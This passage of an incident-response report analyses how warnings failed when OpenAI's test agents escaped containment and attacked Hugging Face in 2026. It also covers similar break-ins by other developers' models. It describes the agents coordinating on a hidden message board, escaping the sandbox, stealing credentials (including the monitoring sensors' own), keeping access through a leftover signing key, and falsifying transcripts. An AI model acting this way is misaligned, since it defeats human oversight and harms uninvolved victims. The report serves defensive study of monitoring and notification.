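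Several limits reduce this danger. The software can block one connection instead of the whole network, and lift the block after 30 minutes unless a person renews it. It can also stop suspending accounts and alert a person once it has suspended, say, 1% of them in an hour. Evidence that outsiders can't easily fake, such as the use of a decoy credential stored inside the network, can justify a stronger automatic response than text that anyone can send.

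Automation is best suited to actions that are quick and easy to reverse, such as holding a transfer or suspending a token. People should decide whether to delete a model, return to an earlier one or close a customer's account permanently. The response software also needs strong protection, since it can shut everything down.

### Recipients without a security team

A clinic whose computer contractor visits once a week will take three and a half days on average just to read a warning, so more warnings would not help it. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes this as a wider problem, in which warnings keep increasing but the capacity to fix flaws does not. In Verizon's study, the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. The study's data are from 2025, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide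 DBIR finds* (2026) points out that they predate the latest AI models, which can find flaws much faster.

The US government has offered temporary help. From 30 November 2026 until early March 2027, all 55 FBI field offices are running a campaign called Countershift, which is open to local businesses and county administrations as well as large companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI will explain six changes in how organisations need to defend themselves, including how they secure AI, and recommend an action for each. This may help a county with one busy technician decide what to do first, but the technician still has to find the time.

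Small organisations would often be better protected if someone else acted on warnings for them. A company that provides a chatbot to 500 clinics can update it once for all of them. If its contract allows, a hosting company can block outside access to a vulnerable Langflow server and then tell the server's owner. A clinic can give its contractor written permission to disconnect a system at any hour, and have urgent warnings sent to the contractor's phone.

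Warnings for these recipients should begin with one step that a non-specialist can take, such as "disconnect this computer from the internet and call your supplier". The clinic may then have to do without the chatbot until the contractor's next visit.

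## How warning worked in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Both companies published detailed accounts, so readers can trace each signal and how people responded to it. Other incidents are less well documented, but some show how long an organisation can go without being told about a break-in.

### The attack on Hugging Face

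OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to contain the agents. The agents escaped and searched Hugging Face for information that might help them pass the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

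No criminal directed the agents, but Hugging Face, like any victim, still had to notice the intrusion, cancel the stolen credentials and warn its users. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, and the times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Distance from the first theft |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | 46 days before |
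| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, and takes it offline | 6 days before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | 3 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confirmed secrets from Hugging Face's servers | – |
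| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | 2 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack and advises its users | 5 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the companies connect their investigations | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 days after |

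Hugging Face contained the attack and warned the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI had far more time to prevent the attack because the first signs appeared on its own network.

### The signs OpenAI had beforehand

The agents communicated through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking whether another agent had a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents were also reaching the internet, and around that time an internal OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

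This knowledge apparently did not reach the people who needed it. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Wohlstetter found that the same weakness existed before Pearl Harbor.

On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

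This failure resembles the one in Korea in 1950, when the analysis was roughly right but nobody acted on it. The decision may have seemed reasonable, because ExploitGym is supposed to make agents hack things and staff could easily have thought this expected hacking had set off the alert. Nobody asked whether the agents were attacking anything outside their assigned targets.

OpenAI recognised the full compromise of Artifactory only after the agents overloaded it and caused an outage on 4 July. The next day, responders found unauthorised accounts and programs on the server. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt version was running early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight agents reached the internet again by another route, because the repairs had fixed one flaw but had not changed the agents' reasons to look for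 a way out.

A near miss also occurred between the repair and the second escape. On 6 July the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, about 35 hours before an attempt succeeded. OpenAI's report lists these failures but describes no response to them. Three rejected requests would normally be weak evidence of a problem, but these were much stronger evidence because OpenAI had just rebuilt the server after agents took it over.

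The new message board should have been easier to notice. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the main board and sent over a thousand messages. This was more than two days before the first theft from Hugging Face. By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A simple count of how often each agent wrote to the package server might have revealed the activity, since agents that only install software have little reason to write to it.

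Whether any model had solved a task before was another useful signal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and OpenAI thinks some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. A developer with limited staff could watch long runs on unsolved tasks first, although it would need records from earlier runs to know which tasks were unsolved.

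OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI assessed this after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false positive rate.

An alert also has to lead to action, as the events of 27 June show. The test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI's new rules shift the burden of proof, because staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive.

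The earlier signs look clearer in hindsight. OpenAI's report does not give the number of other network scanning alerts that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of the June alert. Ignoring it was a serious mistake if it was the only such alert that month, but more understandable if it was one of 500. Even then, the link to an unauthorised message board should have made it stand out.

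Outsiders have also checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR mostly examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. The explanation of why staff missed or dismissed the early signs therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

### What Hugging Face could see

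Hugging Face had much less warning. The agents first broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base from 9 July, about two days before they took anything from Hugging Face's servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from the agents' logs on a machine outside its network. Hugging Face could not have watched those logs during the attack.

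One earlier signal was the exposure of 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. An agent found them on the morning of 10 July and shared them on the message board, 19 hours before the first theft from Hugging Face's servers. Regular scans of public datasets for exposed credentials might have found these first, allowing Hugging Face to cancel them. The agents might still have found others, since they had already come across six exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

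The attack became much more serious over the weekend. The agents obtained the first secrets at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July but did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07. If someone had recognised the first theft and cancelled the stolen credentials at once, Hugging Face would have had more than 11 hours to close the flaw. After running their first commands, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

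Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected suspicious activity during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze. But nobody raised the priority of the alerts as they should have, so staff did not connect them while the attack was running. A language model that sorts security alerts eventually helped to do so.

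Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Staff had cut network access before the agents' last recorded action on Monday afternoon, so they probably recognized the intrusion on Sunday or Monday, at least 19 hours after the first theft and possibly more than two days after it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

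Hugging Face then had to find out what the agents had taken. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and that the stolen credentials did not leave its network in the process. A company that plans to use a model in an emergency should test beforehand whether the model will read an attack log.

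The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets. If Hugging Face had relied on that scan to decide which credentials to cancel and whom to warn, it would have missed the rest.

Hugging Face warned its users about three days after the attack ended. It explained that the intruder had entered through a malicious dataset, and advised everyone to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. Publishing before the investigation finished was sensible, because replacing a token takes little effort and users could do it immediately.

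The notice was less useful as a warning to other companies because it contained no network addresses, file hashes or account names for them to search for. The detailed timeline followed 11 days later, on 27 July. Anyone whom Hugging Face did not contact directly might also have missed the notice. In the comments below it, one reader asked whether there was a feed for future security warnings.

### Two investigations of the same attack

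After Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI was asking as a worried customer, and neither company knew that it was talking to the other party in the attack.

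On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on its own research servers. At first OpenAI saw no connection to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. While investigating, it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

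The companies held matching evidence without realising it. It is unclear when Hugging Face first found OpenAI's server address. If it already had the address when OpenAI made contact on 17 July, comparing their evidence could have solved the case three days sooner. But Hugging Face believed it was dealing with an unknown attacker and had reported the intrusion to the police, so it had reason to be careful about who saw the evidence.

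The three-day delay mattered because OpenAI's agents were still running. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Agents using another internal model also found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to create a new administrator credential. If OpenAI had understood the Hugging Face attack by 17 July, it would probably have shut down the tests and searched for anything earlier agents had left behind before this happened.

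OpenAI also lost time on the day of the alert. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, over five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. A stronger attacker might have used those to interfere with the alarm. OpenAI's new rules for monitoring agents' reasoning allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to decide. Even if staff had used all of that time, they would have paused the tests by 13:03.

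Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. An inventory of models and where they run, as recommended earlier for companies that receive warnings, would have helped here too.

Reuters reported in July that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for days. OpenAI replied that the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's later report supports Reuters' main claim, since it dates the first evidence of a connection to 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

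### Warnings about shared software

The same events led to a separate warning about Artifactory, which many other organisations use. Agents first exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to gain administrator access on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July and told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, the next day.

| Step | Date | Time since first use of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the flaw by agents | 26 June | – |
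| First alert about the agents' activity | 27 June | 1 day |
| Recognition of the compromise | 5 July | 9 days |
| Private notice to JFrog | 6 July | 10 days |

Nearly all the delay came before OpenAI understood that its server had a flaw. It then told the manufacturer, JFrog, within about a day. JFrog needed this notice before it could prepare a fix and warn its customers, who could have done little to find the flaw themselves. OpenAI later reported more flaws that the agents had found, and it helped JFrog check the patches. OpenAI's report does not say when other Artifactory users received the patches.

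Fixing the first flaw did not make the program safe, because the agents exploited others between 8 and 13 July. A customer who installed only the first patch would have remained exposed. In such cases a manufacturer could warn customers that attackers are studying the product closely, and advise them to restrict access to it even after installing the update.

Warning works differently when victims download the malicious software themselves, because it has to reach everyone who already has a copy. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a repository that falsely used OpenAI's name. Researchers who found it assumed, reasonably, that OpenAI had published it, and its popularity would have made it look even safer. Hugging Face could prevent some of these downloads, and the need for a warning, by checking who may publish under a well-known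 company's name.

An AI model can also publish malicious software itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the Python Package Index during a test, and the package ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems had no part in the test and needed a direct warning.

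### Notice after other break-ins by agents

The package was part of a wider disclosure. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The announcement came three to four months after the earliest test began.

Affected organisations may have been told about an attack before it was publicly disclosed. Private notice is more urgent, because an organisation that hears about a stolen password can cancel it the same day. Public disclosure helps others learn from the attack, and it can reasonably wait until the victim has fixed the weakness. A developer that publishes after 100 days may have told the victim on day 2 or day 99, and only the earlier notice would be a good warning.

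The same distinction applies to the companies whose systems a Gemini model entered in May. If someone told them about the intrusion within days, they could have checked the logs while they were still complete and replaced credentials before anyone else used them. A public announcement months later would have come too late for much of that work.

The longest documented delay was 84 days. An AI agent accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September. An organisation that keeps detailed access logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries more than three weeks before being told. A late notice can therefore leave the victim relying on the operator's description of what the agent saw, with no way to check it.

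Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the attack prompted other developers to search their own records. If so, the public account of one incident served as a warning to companies that had similar incidents without knowing it, and some signs of those incidents had probably been in their logs for weeks.

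### Where the useful warnings came from

The earliest signals of the Hugging Face attack all came from inside OpenAI, whose agents were misbehaving. These signals gave between two days and more than six weeks of warning, but only to OpenAI. Hugging Face could have used one outside signal, the exposed credentials, which gave it less than a day. An organisation that an AI agent may attack therefore depends heavily on the agent's operator to notice warning signs and report them.

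In this case the operator did neither in time. The first public warning came from the victim, which had detected the attack with its own tools. The delays before private notice also show that warning depended on the operator.

| Party that needed to know | First access or exploitation | Private notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| JFrog | 26 June | 6 July | 10 days |
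| Australian government | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, and told JFrog a day after it found the flaw. Faster notification would therefore have saved very little time in either case, while earlier detection would have saved more than a week. Legal deadlines would not have shortened those nine or ten days much either, because they start only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

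Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's technical report mentions any help from an ISAC, the Frontier Model Forum or CISA. Hugging Face went to law enforcement and outside forensic specialists, and the two companies linked their investigations through direct contact. If Hugging Face had given the Artifactory server's address to a sharing body, that body could have asked its members whether anyone recognised it. This would have worked only if OpenAI was a member and the body passed on the request quickly, but Hugging Face would not have had to guess whom to ask. The proposed SAFE exchange is partly a response to these incidents.

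Smaller victims probably had even less chance of a useful warning. The owner of the application hosted by Modal was the first known outside victim of the July attack, two days before Hugging Face, and may have had no security team. OpenAI describes working with affected third parties but gives no date on which anyone told this owner or the person whose outside account the agents used to store stolen data.

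### Why these cases are a biased sample

Known incidents are a poor guide to how often early warning works, because companies seldom publish the threats they stop early. If OpenAI had ended the test on 27 June, it would have produced an internal report about a misbehaving server. Hugging Face would have had nothing to disclose, and OpenAI little reason to publish a long technical report.

Published cases can greatly understate how often early warning works. Suppose 100 serious threats arise in a year, and defenders stop 80 of them early. If companies publish 4 of those 80 successes and 12 of the 20 failures, only a quarter of the 16 public cases are successes, even though early warning worked 80% of the time.

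Attacks that nobody noticed bias the record in the other direction. If another 50 attacks had succeeded without detection, the true success rate in the example would be 53%. Nobody can estimate the number of undetected attacks from published cases, so these cases can't establish whether warning usually succeeds or fails. They are better evidence of the specific ways it can fail.

Some kinds of incident are also more likely to appear in the record. The July attack involved well-known companies, and the victim chose to disclose it publicly before knowing who was responsible. Unauthorised actions during tests may be easier to reconstruct than attacks by criminals or foreign governments, because the developer has the agents' logs and can read their reasoning, which it can't do with a human who steals a model's weights.

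Even good records can mislead investigators. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read in the time available, so it left much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

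Researchers who depend on a company's cooperation also face pressure. METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and says this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it points out.

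More systematic records would reduce these biases. METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by agents routinely and investigate the most serious cases in depth, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. To be useful for early warning, the logs would need to include alerts that staff dismissed and threats they stopped, with the time of each decision. Researchers could then compare the alert of 27 June with similar alerts that did not precede an incident.
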